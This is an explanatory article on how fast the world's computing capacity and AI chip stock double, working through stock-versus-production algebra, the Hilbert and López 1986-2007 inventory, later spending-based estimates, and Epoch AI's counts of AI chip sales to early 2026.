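# How fast the world's computing capacity doubles, and whether chip production keeps pace

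## Stock, annual production and doubling time

The world's computing capacity is the number of operations per second that all its computers could perform if they were fully used. It grows when manufacturers ship new machines and shrinks when owners scrap or switch off old ones. Researchers estimate it because it limits how much computation anyone can do in a year, including how many AI models companies can train and run. The first detailed inventories covered every kind of computer from 1986 to 2007. The most frequent estimates in 2026 count only AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning, and track their quarterly sales.

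Figures for the growth of computing capacity may refer to the total stock or to the amount produced each year. The two can grow at different rates for years, and published figures do not always make clear which one has doubled. Relating the two takes little more than a geometric series.

### Units, and what they leave out

Computing capacity is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which are numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. A chip usually performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so totals in FLOP/s are comparable only at the same bit width.

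For AI chips, the research organisation Epoch AI uses another unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, and it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts every other chip by dividing its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations ("dense" excludes any speed-up from skipping zeros) by the H100's peak rate, which is about 2 × 10^15 per second. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3, and Nvidia's B300, from 2025, as about 2.5. Because newer chips can count for more, capacity can grow much faster than the number of chips.

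These figures all measure peak arithmetic performance. Running a language model also requires fetching the model's numbers from memory and often passing results between chips, and the arithmetic circuits stand idle until the data arrives. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, therefore models the cost and speed of serving language models with limits on memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency as well as arithmetic. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* groups the two chips together and counts each as one H100-equivalent.

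Useful capacity doubles as fast as peak capacity only if chips deliver a constant share of their peak, such as a third, and that share changes. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 finding by Jason Li on agentic inference, the running of models that work through long tasks in many steps. Li's index accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x in a year, doubling about every five and a half months, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x, doubling in just under nine months. One index over one year is weak evidence for a general rule, and Epoch AI still considers operations per second the most useful single measure, but the doubling time of peak capacity should not be treated as the doubling time of useful output.

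### The stock equation

The *stock* is all the computing capacity in existence at a given moment. *Production* is the capacity newly made or sold in a given period, here a year. The *retirement rate* is the share of the stock that owners scrap or switch off each year. Just as births and deaths change the size of a population,

change in stock = production − retirement rate × stock.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, contains the same equation in continuous time, with a constant retirement rate. According to the paper, computing hardware should lose value faster than most other capital because chips break down and more efficient successors make the working ones uncompetitive.

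Suppose first that nothing retires and that production has always grown by the same factor G each year. If last year's production was P, production in the year before was P/G, in the year before that P/G², and so on back. The stock is the sum of the series:

stock = P × (1 + 1/G + 1/G² + …) = P × G/(G − 1).

Under steady exponential growth, the ratio of stock to annual production, G/(G − 1), is constant. The stock therefore grows by the same factor G each year as production, so an estimate of how fast one grows also applies to the other.

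If annual production grows 2.5-fold each year (G = 2.5), the stock is 2.5/1.5, or 1.67, times last year's production, so last year's production makes up 60% of the stock. In a stock of 100 units, 60 date from last year, 24 from the year before, 9.6 from the year before that, and a little over 6 from all earlier years. Real AI chips come fairly close to that 60% share. Epoch AI estimates that over 10 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, out of about 20 million in all the years it covers.

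With retirement, the multiplier becomes G/(G − 1 + r), where r is the fraction of the stock retired each year. If owners had always retired 20% of the stock each year, annual production of 60 units would imply a stock of 88 units instead of 100. The stock would still grow 2.5x a year.

### From growth factors to doubling times

A quantity that grows by a factor G each year has grown by G^t after t years. Setting G^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time, in months:

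doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln G.

The installed stock of Nvidia AI chips has grown by an estimated 2.3x a year since 2019, a doubling time of 10 months. AI chip sales by all major designers have grown by an estimated 3.3x a year since 2022, a doubling time of 7 months. Since 2024, those sales have grown by an estimated 2.5x a year, a doubling time of 9 months.

An annual growth *factor* of 2.5x is a growth *rate* of 150%, because the quantity gains 1.5 times its starting size over the year. Small differences in doubling time also become large differences in growth over several years. A quantity that doubles every ten months grows about 2.3x a year and 64x in five years, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3x a year and 390x in five years.

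A doubling time calculated from a single year's growth predicts the next doubling only if the annual growth factor stays the same.

### When production stops growing

If annual production stayed at last year's 60 units, the stock of 100 units would grow linearly. It would need 100 more units to double, which would take 100/60 of a year, or 20 months. The next doubling would need 200 more units and take 40 months, and the one after that would take 80 months. If production instead kept growing 2.5x a year, each doubling would take 9 months.

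| Years after the freeze | Stock if production keeps growing 2.5x | Stock if production stays at 60, no retirement | Stock if production stays at 60, 20% retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 160 | 140 |
| 2 | 625 | 220 | 172 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 280 | 198 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 340 | 218 |
| 5 | 9,766 | 400 | 234 |

Retirement has a much larger effect here than under steady growth. In the last column, the first year adds 60 units and removes 20, for a net gain of 40. Retirement takes 20% of the stock each year, so it rises as the stock grows and would equal production at 60/0.2 = 300 units. The stock therefore approaches three times its starting level but never exceeds it. It doubles only once, after a little over three years.

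Freezing spending would slow the stock's growth less than freezing production, because a dollar buys more computing capacity every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year and notes that the stock could keep growing for years under flat spending. In the example, flat spending would raise production from 60 to 78 units in the first year and to 101 in the second. If no chips were retired, the first two doublings would take about 15 and 20 months, and later ones would approach 32 months, the doubling time for growth of 30% a year.

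### How long chips stay in the stock

A constant retirement rate simplifies the algebra, but it assumes a month-old chip is as likely to be retired as a ten-year-old one. If chips are retired mainly because of age, a fast-growing stock loses very little, since few of its chips are old. When the stock grows 2.5x a year and no chips are retired, only 6% of it is more than three years old. Only 1% is more than five years old, so scrapping every chip at that age would barely reduce the stock.

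Estimates of chip lifespan vary widely. For its count of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumed a mean life of five years, roughly midway between the estimates from two records of failures. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan processors for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per processor. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) recorded 268 processor-related failures among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training the language model Llama 3.1, or about one failure per processor every nine years. Failures in either record may not have destroyed the chip, so both figures are lower bounds on physical life. When Epoch AI reran its count with mean lives of three and nine years, growth stayed at 2.3x a year and the total stayed between 3 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

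Chips go out of date for the most demanding work before they break. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs at least as new as Nvidia's V100 and found that developers last used them to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, a median of 3.9 years after release. After that, a chip can still run finished models or train smaller ones, and it counts as part of the stock as long as it does so.

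This is why Epoch AI calls the effect of depreciation negligible and leaves it out of its trend for chip sales. The reasoning holds while production grows fast. It would fail within a few years if annual production stopped growing, because the chips from the last big production years would reach the end of their lives at about the same time. Suppose production stays at 60 units a year and every chip lasts exactly five years. The stock at first grows almost as fast as it would with no retirement. After four years it consists of five equal annual cohorts, 300 units in total, and stops growing. A 20% retirement rate gives the same ceiling, since both assumptions imply an average life of five years. But with fixed lifetimes, growth barely slows until the stock has almost reached the ceiling.

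### Why the stock lags production

Production can jump or stall within a year. The stock contains the production of many years, so it responds more slowly.

If production in the earlier hundred-unit example grows sixfold in one year, from 60 to 360 units, and nothing is retired, the stock grows by less, 4.6x, from 100 to 460 units. Production then returns to growing 2.5x a year. It reaches 900 units in the first year after the surge, while the stock grows 2.96x, to 1,360. In the next two years, the stock grows 2.65x and then 2.56x. The stock outpaces production for several years because the surge leaves it smaller relative to annual production, at 460 units against 360, compared with 100 against 60 before. Each new year's output is therefore a larger addition to the existing stock.

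Such claims are easy to check if no capacity is retired. If a share s of the stock was added in the last twelve months, the stock grew by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A share of 60% means the stock grew by a factor of 2.5, and a share of two thirds means it tripled.

AI chips went through something like this surge. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled while newly installed capacity grew 2.7x. One would expect the stock to grow faster than new installations two years after a surge. Gaps in the early data may also explain at most a small part of the difference. Records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes the earlier stock look slightly smaller than it was, but Epoch AI puts these manufacturers at under 10% of production in early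 2024.

A slowdown in production reaches the stock with the same delay. In the frozen-production example, the growth factor of production drops from 2.5 to 1 at once. If nothing is retired, the stock still grows 1.6x in the first year, 1.4x in the second and 1.3x in the third. Someone tracking only the stock might take years to notice that production had stopped growing.

Epoch AI describes its factor of 3.3x as the growth of global computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold in each quarter, which is production. If growth were steadily exponential, sales and the stock would grow by the same factor. Over a period that includes the surge of 2023, the two factors may differ.

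Shipping chips to a data centre and installing them adds a further delay. Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are running. About 20 million H100-equivalents had reached buyers by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were operating at that date if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay lowers the operating stock without changing its long-run growth rate, because the operating stock equals the delivered stock of a few months earlier. If the delay shortens, the operating stock gets a one-off boost. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

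### Why faster growth can imply a smaller stock

Researchers often know last year's production, or can work it out from sales revenue and prices, but have no inventory of older machines. They then have to infer the stock by multiplying production by G/(G − 1). For a given level of production last year, faster past growth implies a smaller stock. If last year's production was 60 units and nothing retires, the stock is 300 units if production has been growing 1.25x a year, 120 at 2x, 100 at 2.5x and 86 at 3.3x.

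Faster growth gives a smaller stock here because the calculation fixes production at the end of the period, so faster growth means that less was produced earlier. If it fixed the first year's production instead, faster growth would give a larger stock, as one would expect.

AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, encountered this effect when it estimated the capacity of all the world's computers from a single year's spending on hardware. It assumed that hardware lasts three years and multiplied the year's purchases by three, which is correct only if purchases are constant. It noted that growing purchases would make the result too high, so believing in faster growth should, counterintuitively, lower the estimate. The error is modest when purchases grow slowly. At 1.25x a year, the correct multiplier for a three-year life is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. At 2.5x a year, it is 1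 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56, and multiplying by three would overstate the stock by almost a factor of two.

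## Estimates for all the world's computers since 1986

The capacity of all the world's computers can be estimated by counting the machines and multiplying by what each can do, or by multiplying spending on hardware by the computing capacity a dollar buys. The most detailed count ends in 2007 and shows total capacity doubling about every 14 months. A spending-based estimate for the end of 2015 implies that capacity took at least three years to double after 2007. Growth may have slowed, but the spending-based estimate assumes a price for computing that looks several times too high.

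### Counting the machines

The estimates come from Hilbert and López's 2011 *Science* article, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, which covers 60 technologies for storing, transmitting and processing information between 1986 and 2007. For computing, they multiplied the number of installed devices of each type by the performance of one device and added the results. The machines installed in any year date from several different years, so they used a separate performance figure for each year's machines instead of treating every computer as new. They drew on 1,120 sources, including databases from international organisations, manufacturers' product specifications and historical inventories compiled by individuals. They filled gaps by interpolation and looked for a reasonable middle value where sources disagreed.

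Hilbert and López divided computers into two groups. *General-purpose* computers perform tasks their users choose. They come in six families: personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, mobile phones and other handhelds, and pocket calculators. *Application-specific* computers sit inside another machine and do a fixed job. Hilbert and López included three kinds: digital signal processors, which translate between analogue and digital signals in modems and CD players; microcontrollers, which run microwave ovens and parts of cars; and graphics processing units (GPUs), which control what appears on a screen.

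Hilbert and López's two-part article on their methods, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), gives the combined totals for both groups in instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program.

| Year | General-purpose computers | Both groups | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 41% |
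| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 20% |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 16% |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 3% |

The combined total grew about 270,000-fold in 21 years, or 81% a year, which means it doubled every 14 months. General-purpose capacity grew 61% a year and doubled every 17 to 18 months, while application-specific capacity grew 86% a year and doubled every 13 months. Growth of the total sped up, with the doubling time falling from 17 months in 1986 to 1993 to 13 months in 1993 to 2000 and 12 months in 2000 to 2007. Part of that acceleration occurred because application-specific capacity, which grew faster, made up an increasing share of the total.

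Hilbert and López found that annual growth in the world's general-purpose computing capacity was roughly 40% until the early 1990s, peaked at 88% in 1998 and then slowed to about 60%.

Very little of this capacity was in large installations. In 1986 pocket calculators supplied 41% of general-purpose capacity, more than any other type of device. Personal computers supplied 86% in 2000 and 66% in 2007. In 2007 videogame consoles supplied another 25%, mobile phones 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, and supercomputers 0.03%.

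Most of the capacity also went unused. When Hilbert and López weighted general-purpose machines by the hours people reported using them, they got only 6% to 9% of installed capacity. Even that overstates use, because a processor is mostly idle while someone types. Weighting by hours raises servers' share of capacity in 2007 from 3% to 11% and supercomputers' share from 0.03% to 4%, because those machines run for more of the day.

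### What the count leaves out

The general-purpose inventory is close to complete, but the application-specific one is only a sample. Hilbert and López counted three prominent kinds of application-specific chip because these were enough to show that the group had more capacity than general-purpose computers and that its lead was growing. They left out simpler logic chips and much else. They noted that even a roulette wheel is strictly an application-specific computer, since it generates random numbers. The 2007 figure of 1.96 × 10^20 therefore covers most of the devices that people would call computers and a selection of other devices.

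The choice of unit is a larger source of error. In the second part of their 2012 article, Hilbert and López measured performance in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, on a standard test program called Dhrystone 1.1, because records from the 1980s and 1990s mostly use that unit. MIPS figures favour some processor designs over others. The industry rates supercomputers and GPUs in FLOP/s, so the researchers had to convert those ratings into MIPS. From the mid-1990s on, GPUs provided more capacity than any other kind of device in the inventory. Much of the 2007 total therefore depends on that conversion, and on how one compares a chip that repeats simple arithmetic thousands of times in parallel with one that runs a word processor.

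The figures also exclude improvements in software. A million instructions accomplished more in 2007 than in 1986, because programmers had found faster algorithms. Nobody collects the statistics needed to include this gain, namely which algorithms the world's computers run and how often. Hilbert and López considered their computing estimates less solid than their estimates for storage and communication, for which information theory supplies a natural unit, the bit.

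### Growth of 58% or 61% a year

The abstract of the 2011 article gives a growth rate of 58% a year for general-purpose computing and 83% for application-specific computing. The 2012 article gives 61% and 86%. The difference seems to come from a revised appendix, mentioned in the 2012 article, that slightly changed some of the 2007 figures.

The totals in the 2011 article imply that general-purpose computing capacity grew by 61% a year, not 58%. Capacity rose from 3.0 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second over 21 years, a factor of about 21,000. Growth of 58% a year would have produced a factor of only 15,000. The lower figure may come from a different way of averaging. For instance, spreading the same growth over 22 calendar years instead of the 21 intervals between them gives 57%. The difference has little effect on the doubling time, which is 18.2 months at 58% and 17.5 months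 at 61%.

### More devices and better devices

Computing capacity is the number of devices times their average performance, so it can grow because people own more machines or because the average machine gets faster. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by…*, separated the two. The number of general-purpose devices grew by 8% a year and their average performance by 49%, so their total capacity grew by 61% a year (1.08 × 1.49 = 1.61). For application-specific devices, the rates were 14% and 63%, so total capacity grew by 86% a year (1.14 × 1.63 = 1.86).

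| Group and period | Growth in number of devices, per year | Growth in average performance, per year | Growth in capacity, per year | Doubling time of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 1986–1993 | 8% | 36% | 47% | 22 months |
| General-purpose, 1993–2000 | 7% | 70% | 82% | 14 months |
| General-purpose, 2000–2007 | 10% | 42% | 56% | 19 months |
| Application-specific, 1986–1993 | 16% | 47% | 70% | 16 months |
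| Application-specific, 1993–2000 | 15% | 63% | 87% | 13 months |
| Application-specific, 2000–2007 | 11% | 81% | 101% | 12 months |

Over the whole period, the number of general-purpose devices grew about fivefold, and their average performance rose more than 4,000-fold. If performance had stayed at its 1986 level, general-purpose capacity would have taken nine years to double.

The extra growth during the late-1990s surge came entirely from faster machines. This is surprising because personal computers and the internet were spreading to ordinary households, yet the number of general-purpose devices grew slightly more slowly than before. The number of application-specific devices grew more slowly in each period while their performance grew faster, which Hilbert attributes mainly to GPUs.

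"Better" here includes a shift toward more powerful kinds of device. When people replace pocket calculators with personal computers, the average device becomes much faster even if no model of either has improved. The article's text once describes 61% and 86% as growth in the *number* of computers, but according to its table, those are the growth rates for total capacity.

### Extrapolating to 2014

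Hilbert did not extend the computing inventory beyond 2007. The later chapters listed on Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* page update storage and communication to 2014 but omit computing, so anyone who wanted a more recent computing figure had to extrapolate.

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wanted an estimate of the world's computing capacity. According to MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)*, it wanted to know, among other things, how much computing a government could restrict in an emergency, and how much extra capacity someone could obtain at once by running existing computers near their limit. MIRI hired the researcher Vipul Naik to collect data and described the result as a "quick and dirty" starting point for others.

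Naik (2014) estimated that all the world's computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s at full capacity, and that they actually performed 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s. Naik called these figures guesstimates and added that running every computer at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

The earlier trend supports only the bottom of the range for capacity. If the 2007 total had kept growing at 81% a year, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10^22 by 2014. To reach 10^24, it would have had to grow 3.4x every year.

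A misreading may have produced the rest of the range. Naik's notes describe the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second of 2007 as computation that general-purpose computers actually carried out, but Hilbert and López meant what those machines could carry out at full use. Scaling that figure up to allow for idle machines would count the idle time twice. The top of Naik's range for actual use, 10^22, is close to where the trend would have put total capacity in 2014, and the range for capacity is exactly 100 times the range for use. These numbers fit the explanation, but it remains a conjecture because Naik's notes do not derive either range from the inventory step by step.

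### Working back from spending

Two years later, AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* objected that the world could not have paid for so many computers. It takes GPUs as the cheapest hardware on the market, at about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion floating-point operations per second). If hardware lasts three years, keeping one GFLOP/s in service costs about $1 a year. The low end of Naik's range, 10^22 FLOP/s, is 10^13 GFLOP/s and would cost $10 trillion a year. World output was about $80 trillion a year, so spending on computing hardware would have been about 13% of world output at the low end of the range and 1,300% at the high end.

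Grace (2016), who summarised the puzzle for AI Impacts, also compared the stock with the world's wealth. She tripled Naik's range to allow for growth since early 2014 and multiplied it by the same price. The result was $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion, compared with about $250 trillion for all the wealth in the world. She considered whether large projects might own most hardware and get it unusually cheaply. However, AI Impacts' price data already included supercomputers, and Titan, an American supercomputer that combines GPUs with ordinary processors, did not seem cheaper per operation than its chips.

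A similar check supports the 2007 inventory. Grace priced its 2 × 10^14 MIPS at half a cent per MIPS, which makes the stock worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's world output. She concluded that the extrapolation was at fault.

AI Impacts then made its own estimate from annual spending. Hilbert and López had described this approach in their 2012 article as an alternative to counting devices. It requires knowing how much performance a dollar buys, rather than the performance of each kind of machine.

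1. The world spent roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on computer hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per GFLOP/s, that buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. Multiplied by three, for a three-year life, that gives a stock of 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
4. Purchases had probably been growing, and not everyone buys the cheapest hardware, so the true stock should be smaller. Longer lifetimes and falling prices would make it larger. AI Impacts judged that, on balance, its estimate should come down by less than a factor of four, and so lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19.
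5. That is below the 2 × 10^20 of the 2007 inventory. The stock had presumably not shrunk since, so AI Impacts raised the bottom of the range to the 2007 figure.

The final estimate for the end of 2015 is 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Even the top of this range is less than a sixth of Naik's lowest figure.

### Did growth collapse after 2007?

The new estimate implies that growth slowed after 2007. If capacity was 2 × 10^20 in 2007 and at most 1.5 × 10^21 at the end of 2015, it grew at most 7.5-fold. AI Impacts spread this growth over nine years and got a rate of 0% to 25% a year. (Over eight years, the upper figure would be 29%.) At 25% a year, capacity doubles every 37 months, compared with every 12 months between 2000 and 2007.

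The lower figure is zero only because AI Impacts had replaced the bottom of its range with the 2007 total, so it isn't evidence of how much capacity actually grew. The upper figure is informative, and it depends on the price of computing, spending, the lifetime of hardware and the 2007 count.

The price is the most doubtful of these. AI Impacts used $3 per GFLOP/s for 2015. Grace's check of the 2007 inventory used half a cent per MIPS, which is $5 per billion instructions per second. Grace and AI Impacts both treated an instruction as roughly equal to a floating-point operation. On that assumption, computing became only 40% cheaper in eight years, or about 6% a year. But the average device had been getting faster by half or more each year up to 2007. Performance per device and performance per dollar are different measures, but it would be strange for the second to barely improve after the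 first had risen so fast. More likely, the two prices refer to different kinds of operation, or one of them is wrong.

One check is the price of a games console. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' page put a 2017 Xbox at 6 trillion operations per second. At $3 per GFLOP/s, that console would have cost $18,000, but consoles sell for a few hundred dollars. This check is rough because the console came out two years later and the price of a FLOP/s depends on the bit width of the numbers. Still, two years of falling prices cannot account for a difference that large.

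If the right price was 30 cents per GFLOP/s, a tenth of the one AI Impacts used, every figure derived from spending would be ten times higher. The stock at the end of 2015 would be between 7.5 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and it would have grown by between 16% and 62% a year since 2007. A marked slowdown would still be possible but no longer certain. The objection to Naik would be weaker, because 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost 1.3% of world output a year instead of 13%. Naik's upper figure of 10^24 would still be impossible, because it would have cost 130% of world output a year.

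An error in the 2007 count would have much the same effect. AI Impacts acknowledged that Hilbert and López might have overestimated, and the conversion of GPU performance into MIPS is an obvious possible source of error. If the true 2007 total was a tenth of the published one, growth to the top of AI Impacts' range would again be about 62% a year. Smaller errors in both figures could have a similar effect. If the price and the 2007 total were each three times too high, the combined error would be a factor of nine.

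Hardware spending is uncertain by a factor of five. AI Impacts took most of its figures from Statista, a commercial provider of statistics, which gave $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. AI Impacts could not tell why the two figures differed so much, though a broader definition of hardware for 2013 seems the most likely reason. The definition also affects the comparison with 2007, because Hilbert and López counted chips in household appliances and cars, which a market report on computer hardware may well leave out.

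The assumed hardware lifetime has little effect on the estimate. AI Impacts estimated the stock as three times the latest year's purchases. If hardware lasted five years and purchases grew by 25% a year, the stock would be 3.4 times the latest year's purchases.

Growth may still have slowed. AI Impacts suggested that hardware prices had stopped falling so fast, or that buyers were getting less benefit from additional computers and so spent less on them. In Hilbert's figures, the number of devices grew by about 10% a year between 2000 and 2007. If it kept growing at that rate while capacity grew by 25%, the average device improved by only 14% a year, down from 42% for general-purpose and 81% for application-specific machines. Smartphones could explain some of such a drop, because they are slower than desktop computers and billions of people buying them lowers the average even when every model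 is improving. But this hardly explains why GPUs, which had driven most of the earlier growth, would suddenly stop getting faster.

The April 2020 version of the AI Impacts page opens with a warning that it is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015, because of information AI Impacts had not yet incorporated. It refers readers to a newer analysis that covers only GPUs and Google's TPU AI chips. The figure of 25% a year is therefore a poor guide to how fast the world's computing capacity grew after 2007. The comparison shows only that the spending data are consistent with growth somewhere between very slow and nearly as fast as before, depending on which price one uses.

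### Estimates since then

Researchers at the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group, estimated that the total supply of computing had grown by about 60% a year since the 1970s, doubling every 18 months (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024, *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*). Like Hilbert and López, they multiplied numbers of devices by average performance, but for only two years. For 1971 they counted mainframes and minicomputers, and for 2023 personal computers, mobile devices and servers.

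Growth of 60% a year multiplies capacity about 40 billion times over 52 years, so even large errors at either end hardly affect the annual rate. If the 2023 total were ten times too high or too low, the rate would be 53% or 67% instead of 60%. The long span also means that the estimate cannot show what happened after 2007. If capacity had grown by 61% a year except for nine years at 25%, the average would still be 54%, and a calculation this rough could not reliably distinguish that slowdown from steady growth. The estimate's device categories correspond to Hilbert and López's general-purpose group without the consoles, so the agreement with their 61% is encouraging but is little evidence about the chips inside other machines.

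All more recent estimates are rough guesses. The reader who brought up the Xbox also estimated the world total for November 2021 at 1.5 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is less than Hilbert and López found for 2007. The figure is that low because the comment treats a teraflop as a billion operations per second instead of a trillion. With that corrected, the assumed 4 billion personal computers at 3 teraflops each add up to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. This would mean growth of about 34% a year since 2007, but it assumes that the average device is about as fast as a decent laptop, and nobody has checked that.

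The economist Brad DeLong guessed in May 2026 that computers worldwide had 5 × 10^20 operations per second in intensive use at any moment (DeLong 2026, *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*). He needed the number only to work out what share of the world's computing his desktop computer could do. The guess looks low. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second at their peak. DeLong's figure would be right only if the world were intensively using little more than 1% of that capacity and no other computing hardware.

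There appears to be no current count of all the world's computers. The last detailed inventory covers 2007, and extrapolations from it depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Capacity was 1.96 × 10^20 operations per second in 2007. By 2025, it would have reached about 10^22 if it grew 25% a year, 9 × 10^23 at 60%, and nearly 10^25 at 81%. The combined capacity of the AI chips sold by 2025 exceeds the lowest of these totals, although their 8-bit operations are simpler than the ones Hilbert and López counted.

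## Counting AI chips, 2019 to early 2026

AI chips are much easier to count than all the world's computers. Five companies design most of them, the largest reports its AI revenue every quarter, and each chip has a published peak speed. Epoch AI has made two main estimates from such data. In early 2025 it found that the installed capacity of Nvidia's AI chips had doubled every 10 months since 2019. In January 2026 it found that sales by all five designers, measured in computing capacity, had doubled every 7 months since 2022. Most of the difference arises from comparing installed capacity with sales.

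The narrower count measures the capacity companies have for training and running large AI models. It leaves out nearly everything in Hilbert and López's inventory, including personal computers, phones and games consoles, as well as Nvidia's gaming GPUs, although some people use those for AI. The doubling time for AI chips may therefore be very different from the doubling time for all computers.

### Nvidia's installed capacity since 2019

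Nvidia publishes its revenue from data-centre products but not how many chips of each type it sells. To fill the gap, Epoch AI combined the revenue with a list of known clusters, which are large groups of AI chips working together:

1. For each type of chip, it multiplied the number that started running in known clusters by an estimated price. It assumed that prices fall 30% a year after launch.
2. It compared this spending with Nvidia's data-centre revenue three months earlier, to allow for installation. It assumed that 80% of the revenue came from AI chips and the rest from networking equipment. The known clusters accounted for only about a fifth of the spending.
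3. It scaled up the chip counts to match the revenue, assuming that unknown clusters contained the same mix of chips as known ones.
4. It multiplied each count by the chip's peak 16-bit speed and subtracted the chips that had probably failed.

The estimated capacity at the end of 2024 was 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Capacity had grown 2.3x a year, with an interval of 2.2x to 2.5x.

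The list of clusters omits four fifths of them, but this causes limited error because the list only determines how spending is divided among older and newer chips. Total spending is set by Nvidia's revenue. When Epoch AI removed the largest cluster in each quarter, it estimated growth of 2.4x a year. Grouping the data by year instead of by quarter gave 2.1x.

The estimate covers only one company. At the time, Epoch AI thought that Google's TPUs might provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips. Its later database suggests that the TPUs Google bought from late 2022 to the end of 2024 had only about a fifth of the capacity of the AI chips Nvidia sold from 2022 to 2024.

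### The largest AI supercomputers

The list of clusters is also the basis for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of the largest individual machines. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, with data mostly from company announcements, records of AI models and the Top500 list of supercomputers. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, contain AI chips and, when it first ran, have at least 1% of the leading system's performance.

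Pilz and colleagues fitted their main trend to 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Performance grew 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6x a year, which together give about 2.5x (1.6 × 1.6).

The performance of the fastest machine grew more slowly. In early 2019 it was Summit, an American government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. In March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance, which works out to growth of 1.9x a year, or a doubling time of 13 months. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were far above their later trend. They could not tell whether these machines remained the largest until 2021 or whether their data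 missed larger ones. The 2.5x trend therefore describes new systems in the top ten, and depends partly on starting in 2019.

Neither figure measures the world's total capacity. In March 2025, Colossus held about 2% of the AI computing capacity that chip designers had sold since the start of 2022. If xAI had built a second Colossus on another campus, the world total would have risen without changing the record for the largest machine. That record depends on how many chips one owner wants in one place, while the total also depends on how many machines everyone builds, including the many that run finished models for users.

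The chips in the largest machines are also unusually good. Their 16-bit performance grew 1.6x a year, compared with 1.38x for AI chips in general.

Adding up all the systems in the study would not give a reliable total either, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do. If companies disclosed more, the recorded total would grow even without new chips.

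### From revenue to numbers of chips

Epoch AI's chip sales database, released in January 2026, starts from the sellers instead. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents at launch. At full power, those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting the servers and buildings around them.

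*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's AI chip sales in three main steps. It first divides each quarter's AI revenue among chip types, using executives' comments to investors. It then divides the revenue for each type by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100-equivalents.

The B200, the first widely sold chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is an example of this method. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in January 2025. At about $37,000 per chip, that is roughly 297,000 chips. About 70% of that fiscal quarter fell in the last calendar quarter of 2024, so 208,000 of the chips are assigned to that calendar quarter. The database lists 201,000. It should be slightly lower because Epoch AI assumes that 1% to 5% of Nvidia's AI revenue comes from software and other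 non-hardware products. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the database entry is 508,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 434,000 to 593,000.

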